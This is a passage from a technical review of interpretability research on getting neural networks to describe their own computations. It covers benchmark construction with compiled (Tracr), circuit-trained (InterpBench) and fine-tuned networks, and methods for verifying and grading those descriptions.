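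The bottom row of the table is good evidence that a network can describe a task it was never trained to describe. The scores of 71 and 63 per cent are well above the appropriate baseline, which is something like the 39 per cent that networks with arbitrary codes achieve on new tasks. But the writing network is nearer to a probe that answers in sentences than to a report head, because training it did not change the network it described. It also learned by recovering an instruction that was part of the other network's input throughout each trial. Finally, a partner's success shows that an instruction is usable, but not that it correctly describes how the first network did the task.

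### What a shared code would save

In a report head that reads 64 numbers, each possible output needs 65 adjustable numbers. Naming 841 operations separately takes 54,665 adjustable numbers, while describing them with 58 reusable parts takes 3,770. With only four operations, separate names take 260 numbers, and so do two values of a plus two values of b, which means the shared code saves nothing.

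A saving in the head does not guarantee that the layers beneath it will use a shared code. He et al. provide some evidence that training on a variety of operations encourages one. In a two-layer network that solved new operations, one attention head in the first layer arranged pairs of inputs in a circle made up of smaller circles. This pattern broke down in networks trained on fewer operations. However, the pattern encodes the inputs, and it stayed the same whichever operation applied. A head in the second layer had a pattern that changed with the operation, which suggests that it carries information about the task, but the researchers did not show that it works as a code for a and b.

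The July 2026 post on small networks reports an unsuccessful attempt to get a network to form a composite sign. In the post, a sign is a separate, readable direction in the activations that marks which rule applies, and a composite sign is a further direction that combines several simple ones. The post gives three obstacles.

If the composite is a simple function of two signs that already exist, the last part of the network may combine them whenever an answer requires it, so no new direction has to form. The post's example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A linear output can't compute XOR from two separate bits, although an MLP just before it can. AND, which is 1 when both bits are 1, is a better example because a linear output can compute it by adding the bits and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5.

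Making the function harder to assemble creates the opposite problem. The parity of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the bits are random, the parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when two of them are known, so a network that has found two of the three relevant features does no better than one that has found none. Training works by small improvements, and here partial progress doesn't produce any. In the experiments, the networks stopped learning altogether.

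Abedsoltan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a setting with more variety. Each task has a secret pair of positions in a ten-bit string, and the answer is the XOR of the bits at those positions, so there are 45 possible tasks. Transformers trained only on strings and answers stayed barely above chance on held-out pairs, no matter how many other pairs the training set included. When the training examples also contained the intermediate result, the bit at the first secret position, performance on held-out pairs became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

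The remaining obstacle is measurement. A majority vote of three signs is easy to learn, but a linear probe can compute it by adding up the three signs. The probe will therefore succeed even if the network stores only those signs and not the majority as its own direction, so its success can't show that a composite sign has formed.

In the author's view, resource use explains all three. With two or three components and a single way of combining them, recomputing the combination takes fewer resources than storing it. The post suggests looking where a network has many components and repeatedly reuses the same combination, such as in mixture-of-experts models, which choose which of several sub-networks should handle the data. The author lacked the hardware to try this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

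The family ax + by only partly avoids some of these problems. If a network gets a right but not b, every answer is still equally likely for any y other than 0, so training on correct answers gives almost no credit for learning half the operation. This may be why He and colleagues found training so hard. They used rectangular groups because an operation should be easier to learn when one of its two numbers is already familiar. A report with separate outputs for a and b rewards the network for getting either one right. This could provide the learning signal that the answers lack, in which case the report would be helping to create what it describes.

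Testing held-out operations requires descriptions made of parts, such as the coefficients a and b in ax + by, but these descriptions still can't show that the network represents the operation as a whole. Anyone who can read a and b from the activations can name the operation, whether the network has a single representation of 3x + 5y or represents the 3 and the 5 separately.

### Variety is not enough

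Training on many operations can still leave gaps. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that a network can train on nearly all the tasks in a family and still fail on the rest if the experimenter chooses the training tasks badly. The two-part report can fail in the same way. If the experimenter holds out the 29 operations with a = 7, the head trains on the other 812 of the 841 operations but never learns to output "7".

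*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats how much of the range of possible tasks the training tasks cover as a kind of variety separate from the number of tasks. In its experiments, the possible tasks form a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks come from around the opposite pole. The networks generalised to the far side only when the training cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a cap of that size covers three-quarters of the sphere's surface.

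Another objection is that the 841 operations are really one operation with two settings. A network could store a and b and feed them to a single circuit that multiplies and adds. The report head could then read off the two settings, much as the lamp on the calculator follows its wire. With other kinds of operations, such as xy or x² + y, the report would also have to identify the type of calculation.

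The most serious objection is that variety does nothing about cues in the input. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the examples in the prompt identify the operation. If (1, 2) gives 13 and (2, 1) gives 11, then

$$a + 2b = 13, \qquad 2a + b = 11 \pmod{29}$$

and the only solution is a = 3, b = 5. Two random examples settle the matter 96 per cent of the time, and a prompt with 32 examples almost always does. An input-only baseline can do this algebra for trained and held-out operations alike. A report head could therefore name all 168 held-out operations correctly by tracking the examples, and adding more operations would not make the baseline any worse. Arbitrary keys remove the cue, but a network can't work out from a key alone what the key stands for. To withhold 168 names from the report, the experimenter would have to train the network to perform all 841 operations.

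## Producing operations whose true descriptions are known

Training one network on all 841 operations of the form ax + by modulo 29 is also the easiest way to get true descriptions, because the experimenter picks each a and b and so has the label before training starts. That label specifies only the function. To get labels that also describe how the network computes it, an experimenter can compile a program into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a known circuit, meaning a set of components that each do a known part of the task. With language models, experimenters usually either implant a known rule by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or measure what an existing model does and use the measurements as labels.

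### Assigned operations

The label "3x + 5y" is true only if the network computes 3x + 5y. In a small network, the experimenter can check this completely. There are 841 operations, each with 29 × 29 = 841 possible inputs, so 707,281 runs cover every operation on every input. If the network gets an operation wrong, the experimenter should drop its label.

The check can't establish how the network gets its answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and compare the result with the numbers in order. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no duplicates must include them all. A network trained on this task could use any of the six procedures, or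 one that nobody has thought of. Assigned labels can therefore test a network's reports about which function it computes, but not about which algorithm it uses.

### Compiled networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) removed this uncertainty with a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its instructions match the two steps of a transformer layer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

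The main example in the Tracr paper is a program that calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages their marks. On the string "xacx" it works like this:

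| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile this, Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It converts each instruction into a ready-made MLP or attention block and assigns the blocks to layers so that each block runs after those whose results it needs. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices. The finished network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. The MLP in the first layer writes the marks, and the attention head in the second layer writes the fractions. At the last position, that head gives each of the four symbols a weight of about 1/4, which produces the average of 1/2. The first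 layer's attention step and the second layer's MLP do nothing and are there only because every layer must have both.

The experimenter now knows the function, the procedure and the place where each step happens, but this method produces only a narrow range of operations. An attention head in RASP either attends to a position or doesn't, and a RASP program can't express how a language model raises the probability of one word and lowers that of another.

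A compiled network also runs only one program. Like the machine that can only add, it needs no signal for which operation it is performing, so a report head would have nothing to distinguish. An experimenter could write a program that calculates several results and uses a key to choose among them, or train one explainer on many compiled networks. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) took the second approach, with an explainer that read a network's weights and wrote out a program. The explainer reproduced 26 per cent of unseen programs exactly, and 73 per cent of its programs computed the right function. It was about a thousand times larger than the networks it described.

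### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Most of the weights in a Tracr network are zero, which never happens in ordinary training. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to get more realistic weights while keeping the known circuit. They start from a Tracr network and train a new transformer to do the same task, with the work divided among its components in the same way.

Swapping activations between runs enforces the division. For example, the program for counting x's produces the marks 1, 0, 0, 1 on "xacx" and 1, 1, 1, 0 on "xxxc". If the experimenter copies the marks from the "xxxc" run into the "xacx" run, the program's final answer changes from 1/2 to 3/4. The new transformer's answer has to change in the same way when the experimenter swaps the output of the MLP that is supposed to hold the marks. It can't pass by recounting the x's in the input, because that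 would still give 1/2.

This leaves a loophole, since components outside the circuit might do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the answer. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{swap}} + \lambda L_{\text{strict}}$$

where $L_{\text{swap}}$ covers components in the circuit, $L_{\text{strict}}$ covers those outside it, and λ lay between 0.4 and 10 for the main 16 models. Without the strict term, outside components did affect the output.

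The resulting labels are strong but less certain than Tracr's. Training continued until the networks passed every swap in a validation set, so other inputs remain unchecked. When the researchers set components outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping their activations, some of them affected the output. The researchers accept that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, although many in the field consider zeroing an unreliable test. The labels also cover only whole components. They identify the MLP that marks the x's but don't specify how it does so, which is left to training.

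These networks look more like normally trained transformers than the Tracr networks do. Their weights have a distribution close to that of normally trained transformers, and their accuracy changed more as a normal transformer's does when components chosen by a circuit-finding program were removed. They are still tiny, and each performs only one task. Training one usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU, so training a separate network for each of the 841 operations would take that GPU between 35 and 280 days.

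Sun and Toneva used the same technique to make 100 versions of each of their six programs. All 600 networks solve the task with at least 96 per cent accuracy, so neither the input nor a handful of queries reveals which procedure a network follows. A test of reports about algorithms needs a set like this. The networks' activations also differ between procedures, and a report could use those differences. Similarity was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that two groups of networks are harder to tell apart by their activations. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting and duplicate-finding programs averaged 0.01.

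### Implanted changes

None of these networks can describe anything in words. To study a model that can, an experimenter can fine-tune a language model to give it a new preference, rule or behaviour.

Suppose the experimenter wants a model to choose between flats by weighing size against rent. They draw two random weights, say +3 for size and −1 for rent, and generate thousands of choices from

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 s + w_2 r)}}$$

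where s is how much larger flat A is than flat B, r is how much more it costs, both in standard units, and w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. They then fine-tune the model on the choices alone. The weights must never appear in the training text, because the model could then simply repeat them. Each new model gets new random weights, so that the question alone doesn't reveal the correct report.

The experimenter knows which rule generated the data, but not whether the model learned that rule. Suppose the difference in rent equals the difference in size in every training pair, so that r = s. Weights of +3 on size and −1 on rent then produce the same choices as +2 and 0, and a model that learned to ignore rent would fit the data perfectly. If it then reported that rent doesn't matter to it, the report would be true but would be marked false against the label. To avoid this, the experimenter can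 vary size and rent separately, present the fine-tuned model with new pairs, estimate its weights from its choices, and use the estimates as the label. Even then, the model may follow the rule only in questions worded like those in training.

Fine-tuning takes modest compute and the supply of random weights is endless, but the weights all define rules from one family, and the labels again describe only the function. Two projects try to implant a procedure as well. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, train a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal states of a Tracr network layer by layer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a way to write exact circuits into a pretrained model's weights without training. Tracr's own output doesn't work in such a model because it relies on constants in the MLP layers, absolute position numbers and a residual stream without rescaling,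 and current models lack one or more of these.

Implanting a procedure in a model's weights does not guarantee that the model uses it to produce its answers. A language model that can already add may keep using its old method after an exact adding circuit is implanted. To check, the experimenter has to switch the implanted circuit off and see whether the answers change.

### Measured labels

The remaining option is to measure the model as it is, as Li and colleagues do to train their explainer models. To label the effect of changing an activation, they run a model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", copy an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run, and record the model's answer. To label the importance of part of a prompt, they delete a phrase such as "Hint: B" and record whether the answer changes.

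Labels of this kind describe what happened in a particular experiment, so they are as certain as the experiment is repeatable. They are also narrow, because they apply only to the part of the model that the experiment changed. Li and colleagues divided the model's layers into four blocks and replaced the activations of a whole block at once, because smaller replacements would have changed the answer too rarely. A label for a block may therefore be false of any single layer in it.

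Descriptions of internal features are much less certain. The features here are directions in the activations found by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders Li and colleagues used provide about 131,000 features for each layer. A good description should let a reader predict when the feature becomes active, but when a language model made predictions from the existing public descriptions, their average correlation with the real activity was only 0.43. Some of the shortfall may come from the language model's errors in using the descriptions, but a trained explainer learns to imitate these same descriptions.

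None of these measurements identifies an operation such as "adding", which requires reverse-engineering the network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this for small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They rewrite the whole transformer as an equivalent RASP program, which is usually far too long to read, and then use interventions to find a small part that is enough to do the task. The method often recovers a simple program from transformers that also succeed on inputs longer than those in training. There is no comparable guarantee for larger models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

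### Letting programs and language models do the work

A self-description task with hundreds of operations needs more networks than most people will want to build by hand. Producing a large number of them is the easiest part to automate. Thurnherr and Riesen wrote a generator that combines RASP instructions at random and discards programs that fail to compile or take too long. It produced about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, along with their compiled weights.

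The programs are less varied than their number suggests. In a sample of 10,000, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5 per cent had identical code. The sample therefore contains at most 7,000 distinct functions, and the proportion of distinct functions must be lower still in the full set, because each added program may match an earlier one. If matching programs are split between the training and test sets, some of the test functions will also have appeared in training.

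Programs with the same function but different code may not suit reports about procedures, because the differences can be superficial. In one pair, one program takes the absolute value of a count and the other replaces negative values with zero. A count can't be negative, so both instructions leave it unchanged. Thurnherr and Riesen also warn that different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case examining the network couldn't show which label is right. Random programs are also hard to put into words, and Thurnherr and Riesen say that working out what one does can take a person several minutes.

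Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, aimed for programs that do something recognisable, such as replacing each number in a list with the parity of its position. They chose 121 tasks and asked GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. It got 49 right, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo did best, solving 57 of 101 tasks, mostly the easy ones, when given 20 worked examples and five attempts at each task. It wrote correct Python for 96 per cent of the tasks, so the difficulty lay in RASP being an unfamiliar language.

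A program counted as correct if it passed five checks:

1. It ran without errors.
2. It gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs.
3. It passed Tracr's own validator.
4. It compiled into weights.
5. The compiled transformer gave the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The second check needs a reference, so someone had to write an ordinary Python function for every task. The researchers also inspected the programs themselves. Automation saved them less than half of the RASP programming and little of the checking. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) could eventually reduce this work. It presents the first automatic methods for verifying programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP with formally defined semantics, and for constructing them from examples. Together, the two methods take at most 300 seconds per benchmark.

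InterpBench contains 86 networks: 59 from TracrBench programs, 26 from programs that GPT-4 wrote, and one based on a circuit from earlier research on GPT-2. These known circuits did not come with descriptions in words, so Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, annotated 163 components in 84 of the networks by hand, tracing each one back to the line of RASP it implements. They then had language models run their own experiments on the networks and write descriptions. The best model identified the overall task in 83 per cent of cases, but no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of individual components. Newer models may do better, but people would still need to check labels of that quality. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also found too few distinct networks in InterpBench to train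 a circuit-finder that works across tasks, and had to add more.

The newest attempt, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), replaces the compiler with a language model that writes a transformer's weights directly in code. The model is not allowed to train the network, but it sees a score after each version and revises the code 30 to 50 times. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, Claude Opus 5.5 produced networks that solved all 2,000 hidden test problems in both of its runs on every task. The networks usually implement textbook algorithms. For the greatest common divisor, one small block repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two, so 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, then 4 and 0, giving the answer 4.

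A second language model audited every saved network for forbidden training and unreadable edits, and the researchers excluded the few that failed. To test the descriptions, they gave a fresh session a summary of at most 200 words and asked it to rebuild the network. Every rebuilt network solved its task, but this alone proves little because the model can do that without a summary. However, the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without the summary, so the summaries evidently conveyed something about the design.

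This is a large improvement in correctness over GPT-4's 49 programs out of 121, even allowing for the different tasks and the feedback after every attempt. Variety did not improve, because people still chose the tasks and there were only 13. All the experiments, including a larger set on predicting brain activity, cost about $17,500.

### Certainty against realism

| Route | What the experimenter knows | Distinct operations reached | Resemblance to ordinary networks |
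|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned operations | The function, after a full check | 841 in one family | Complete, for a small network |
| Compiled or hand-written weights | Function, procedure and location | 121 in TracrBench; 13 for Mehta and colleagues; thousands of random ones | Very low |
| Training to follow a circuit | Which component does which step, on tested inputs | 86 networks in InterpBench; six procedures for one function in Sun and Toneva | Similar weights, but one task per network |
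| Implanted changes | The rule behind the training data | Unlimited, within one family of rules | A real language model with an artificial addition |
| Measured labels | The result of a particular experiment | About 131,000 features per layer, but no named operations | Complete |

Making labels about procedures more certain tends to make the networks less realistic. A label that names the procedure is certain only if the method rules out every set of weights that computes the same function in another way. Tracr does this by allowing a single set of weights for each program. InterpBench allows any weights that pass the swaps. Ordinary training allows any weights that give the right answers, and which ones result depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. That freedom is largely what makes a network natural, because it lets the optimiser produce weights that, for example,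 store several variables in the same dimensions or spread one step over many components.

Lindner and colleagues saw this conflict when they tried to make their networks more realistic. They froze a compiled network and trained only one matrix, which squeezed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original stored each number's target position as a set of on–off values, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. This happened even though the loss explicitly penalised such departures, and it meant that the program no longer described the network exactly.

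Forcing the simple procedure creates no conflict if ordinary training would have arrived at it anyway. The programs that Huang and colleagues recovered suggest that this sometimes happens on algorithmic tasks.

Tracr networks make self-description too easy. Each variable has its own dimension, so a report head can read it with a single weight, and its success is little evidence that it would work on networks that don't separate variables this way. A report head that fails on compiled networks is unlikely to work on others, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

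Labels known to be correct can also become wrong when the experimenter trains the report together with the network, because the weights change. A compiled network, for example, is then no longer the one the compiler produced. In an InterpBench-style network, the experimenter can keep the swap penalties in the loss while the report trains, so that training has to preserve the circuit. With assigned operations, the experimenter only needs to run the 707,281 cases again to check the labels.

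## Checking thousands of descriptions

A description can be wrong about the function a network computes or about the procedure it uses. A script can check the function by comparing answers millions of times. Checking the procedure requires working out what happens inside the network, and specialists who have studied the same networks still disagree about that.

### Does the network compute the function?

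The full check of the 841 operations of the form ax + by modulo 29 takes 707,281 runs and covers every case. The computation required rises quickly because the number of runs grows with the fourth power of the modulus. The same check takes 88,529,281 runs modulo 97 and nearly a trillion modulo 997.

A few random tests are enough to tell one operation from another. Any two different operations in the family give the same answer on exactly 29 of the 841 inputs, so a wrong description passes one random test 1 time in 29, and three independent tests 1 time in 24,389. Rare mistakes take many more tests to find. If a network gets 1 input in 1,000 wrong, the experimenter needs to test about 3,000 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

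Larger networks accept far more inputs than anyone can run, so it would help to have a method that proves a description correct from the weights. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines how hard this is in general. A rule here has the form

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$$

where N(x) is the network's output for input x, φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output. An example is "if the first input is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1".

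Wurm proves that deciding whether such a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A single input that breaks a rule refutes it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. But every known method that confirms all correct rules relies on a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that this can be avoided. The result covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

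The proof for ReLU networks starts from a logical formula and builds a network that outputs 1 if the input makes the formula true, and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no input makes the formula true. A fast way to check rules would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and no fast method for that is known.

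Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive, meaning that they leave only one possible output for each input. Both questions are at least as hard, except for a simple kind of rule about whether the output rises with the input. If a finite set of the other rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network can only compute a constant. Each of these rules restricts the output at a point but not how it changes from one point to the next, so someone can rearrange the outputs inside a small region of the input space without breaking any rule.

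These results are less discouraging for a self-description task than they look. The last one applies only to inputs that vary continuously, and an arithmetic network sees a finite set of symbols. The others concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easy to check. In the proof for 0-or-1 networks, the difficulty comes entirely from the rule, whose condition can be an arbitrarily complicated formula, unlike "3x + 5y". Wurm does not cover transformers, but their MLPs are feedforward networks, so there is little reason to expect transformers to be easier to check. An experimenter who wants certainty should choose operations with few enough inputs to run them all, but anyone testing a language model has to accept an estimate from a sample.

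### Does it compute the function in the described way?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. In some networks, the vectors for the numbers lie on circles, like the hours on a clock face. The paper describes two procedures that use these circles, and a twelve-hour clock can illustrate both.

The Clock procedure adds angles. On the clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, so the answer is 1. Adding the angles requires the network to multiply values that depend on the inputs, which attention can do.

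The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, inside the circle. The pairs 11 and 2, and 12 and 1, have the same sum, and their halfway points lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. The procedure has trouble with opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates with several circles that have the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of these networks to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

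Both procedures give every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. For inputs x and y, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(x+y-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(x-y)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(x+y-c)\big)$$

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as x and y approach opposite sides. In a network with constant attention, which weights all positions equally, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

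Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for x and in the vector for y. It was 99.37 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33.36 per cent in one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is high when the score of the correct answer hardly depends on the gap between x and y. It was 0.17 in the first network and 0.85 in the second.

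Even if these measures work perfectly, they leave most networks without a label. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had circular vectors. The researchers left the other procedures for future work.

It is also uncertain whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded the two original networks and trained hundreds more. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and examined the values entering them. In both original networks, these values formed the filled disc that the Pizza procedure predicts, with more than 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock version does not arise naturally. They also found that neither of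 the two automatic measures always separates the designs, although average gradient symmetricity still differed considerably between them.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its pattern of output scores, since the circuits that produce the pattern vary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the shape of the activations on the way to the output. An earlier paper from much the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes both networks more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from partial information about its remainders. It also acknowledges that the networks differ at a lower level.

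A report head trained to output "Clock" or "Pizza" would therefore learn labels whose meaning is in dispute. The experimenter can avoid this by labelling something measurable, such as "the score of the correct answer falls when x and y are nearly opposite". Whether this label is true doesn't depend on which group is right about the algorithm, but the label describes less of the procedure.

### The work behind one small network

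Automatic measures exist for modular addition because researchers have studied it for years. *Four algorithms in one tiny brain* (Yudin, 2026) illustrates the work needed for other operations. Yudin trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on division, addition, maximum and the parity of a sum, with numbers modulo 149. He did this five times, from different random starting points. All five networks reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on every operation, and each operation needed its own analysis.

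| Operation | Shape of the activations | Where the shape first appears | Version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A ring in ordinary number order | Vector for the second input | Not written out |
| Division | A ring in order of discrete logarithm | Output of the first attention step | Right on every pair |
| Maximum | A curve in order of size | Input vectors | Right on all 9,409 pairs |
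| Parity of the sum | Two points on one line | Present from the start | Outlined only |

The discrete logarithm turns division into subtraction. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 6 is 3³ and 2 is 3², so 6 divided by 2 is 3¹, or 3. Someone who looked for the ring for division with the numbers in their usual order would see only noise. Yudin got the right order from number theory, but few operations outside mathematics have a theory that provides one.

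The analyses were not independent either. Addition and parity share a direction in the activations, and addition became accurate only around the time parity did. An experimenter who labels each operation separately could miss such a connection.

A working hand-built network, which Yudin regards as the strongest evidence that mechanistic interpretability can offer, shows that the described procedure can do the task. The trained network might still do it differently. In addition, the hand-built maximum works modulo 97, not 149.

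In the intervention tests, Yudin moved the final activations from one answer's position to another's, and the network gave the intended answer 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer. This is good evidence about how the network stores its answers, but it doesn't show which procedure the network used, because the answers have already been computed by the final layer. A test of the procedure would have to intervene earlier, for instance at the attention step where the division ring first appears.

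Some of the work done on one operation can be reused for others. According to Yudin, a hand-built adder needs the same machinery as the divider, with the numbers in a different order. The 841 operations of the form ax + by may share even more, in which case one careful analysis and 841 quick tests could cover them all. A set that also included maximum, sorting and xy would need a new analysis for nearly every type of operation.

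### Grading descriptions in words

A script can grade a report head that outputs a and b as numbers. Descriptions in words need a grader that recognises "triple x, then add five times y" as correct. For arithmetic, the experimenter can have the description translated into code and compare the code's results with the network's answers, but a description of an internal feature can't be translated into code this way.

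Li and colleagues used two automatic graders for their explainer models. The simulator, a language model, predicts a feature's activity from its description. The grade is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compares the explainer's description with the reference description and rates their similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

Li and colleagues report 81.25 per cent agreement between the judge and humans. To measure this, one person compared 100 pairs of descriptions and decided which was better or whether they were equally good. The judge's ratings led to the same decision in 64 cases. The 81.25 per cent includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the person called a tie and the judge rated the descriptions 1 and 0.75. The judge's ratings favoured the opposite of the person's choice in only three cases, so the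 judge is rarely badly wrong, but it is unreliable for small differences. With only 100 comparisons, the 64 per cent is uncertain by about nine points either way.

The public descriptions used as reference labels have a correlation of 0.43, or 43.3 on this scale. The explainer trained on them scored 45.1 or 45.6, depending on the training method. An explainer can score higher than its labels if many of their errors follow no pattern, because it can't easily learn those errors and may instead learn what the correct labels have in common. It will still learn consistent errors. The simulator is not an independent test, because it was trained on descriptions from the same public source.

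Changing the grader can also change the ranking, evidently because resembling the reference description and predicting the feature's activity are different skills. A version of the explainer that had first learned to follow instructions scored 77.1 with the judge, slightly above the ordinary version's 76.2. With the simulator, it scored only 42.7.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They blamed 43.5 per cent of the failures on vague or incorrect reference labels, 18 per cent on features that were active too rarely to describe well and 11 per cent on the judge. Only about 27 per cent were plain mistakes by the explainer. In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The reference label described technical computing terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

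They infer that the automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. This is plausible, but they examined only explanations that scored zero. If an explainer repeats a wrong label, the judge gives it full marks, so their check would miss that error. For the same reason, 43.5 per cent is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong overall.

The effect of such noise is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a fraction e of the reference labels is wrong and a correct description never matches a wrong label. If an explainer is right with probability p and never reproduces a wrong label, its measured accuracy is

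$$A = p(1-e)$$

With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, a perfect explainer scores 90 per cent, and one that scores 95 per cent must have learned to reproduce some of the errors. The errors also shrink the gap between two explainers, so a real advantage of 5 points appears as 4.5. Collecting more examples does not help, because the new labels contain the same proportion of errors. Checking a random sample of labels by hand works better, provided it includes ones on which the explainer scored well.

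### Stale labels and easy questions

Labels can also go stale, because training the report changes the network. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li raises this problem for language models that learn to explain themselves. (The essay carries the date 5 February 2024, but its own citation entry gives February 2026, and it discusses the explainer experiments from 2025. The correct year is therefore 2026.)

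Li lists three ways to deal with labels going out of date as the model changes: produce new ones continuously, renew them at intervals, or keep the old ones and hope that the model changes little. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the target model fixed and training only the explainer. The labels stay true of the target, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the explainer is no longer strictly describing itself once training has changed it.

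When a small network learns to answer and report together, labels for its procedure are more likely to become false during training than labels for its function. The answer term in the loss penalises any departure from 3x + 5y, which helps to keep the function labels true, but it does not prevent the network from switching to another procedure that gives the same answers. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the switch. The experimenter should therefore set aside a fixed group of operations, repeat the procedure tests on them at intervals during training, and renew all the labels if the procedure has changed for more than a small share of the group.

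Li also worries that most questions an experimenter would naturally sample have obvious answers. Anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can give that answer without using information about its internals.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked whether swapping an activation would change the target's answer. At most positions and layers the swap usually left the answer unchanged, but at a few it always changed it, so an explainer could have done well just by learning which were which. They selected examples to balance changed and unchanged answers and to keep any one combination of position and layer from dominating. In the experiment with hints, they worded the hint differently for each target model so that it changed the answer about half the time.

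Balancing did not remove every shortcut. An explainer based on Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome 64.0 per cent of the time when given the swapped activation. An explainer trained without the activation, using only the sentence, the position and the layer, did so 59.9 per cent of the time. It may have used knowledge of how the target model works as well as surface cues, but it can't have read the activation. A score of 64 per cent on this task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reads activations.

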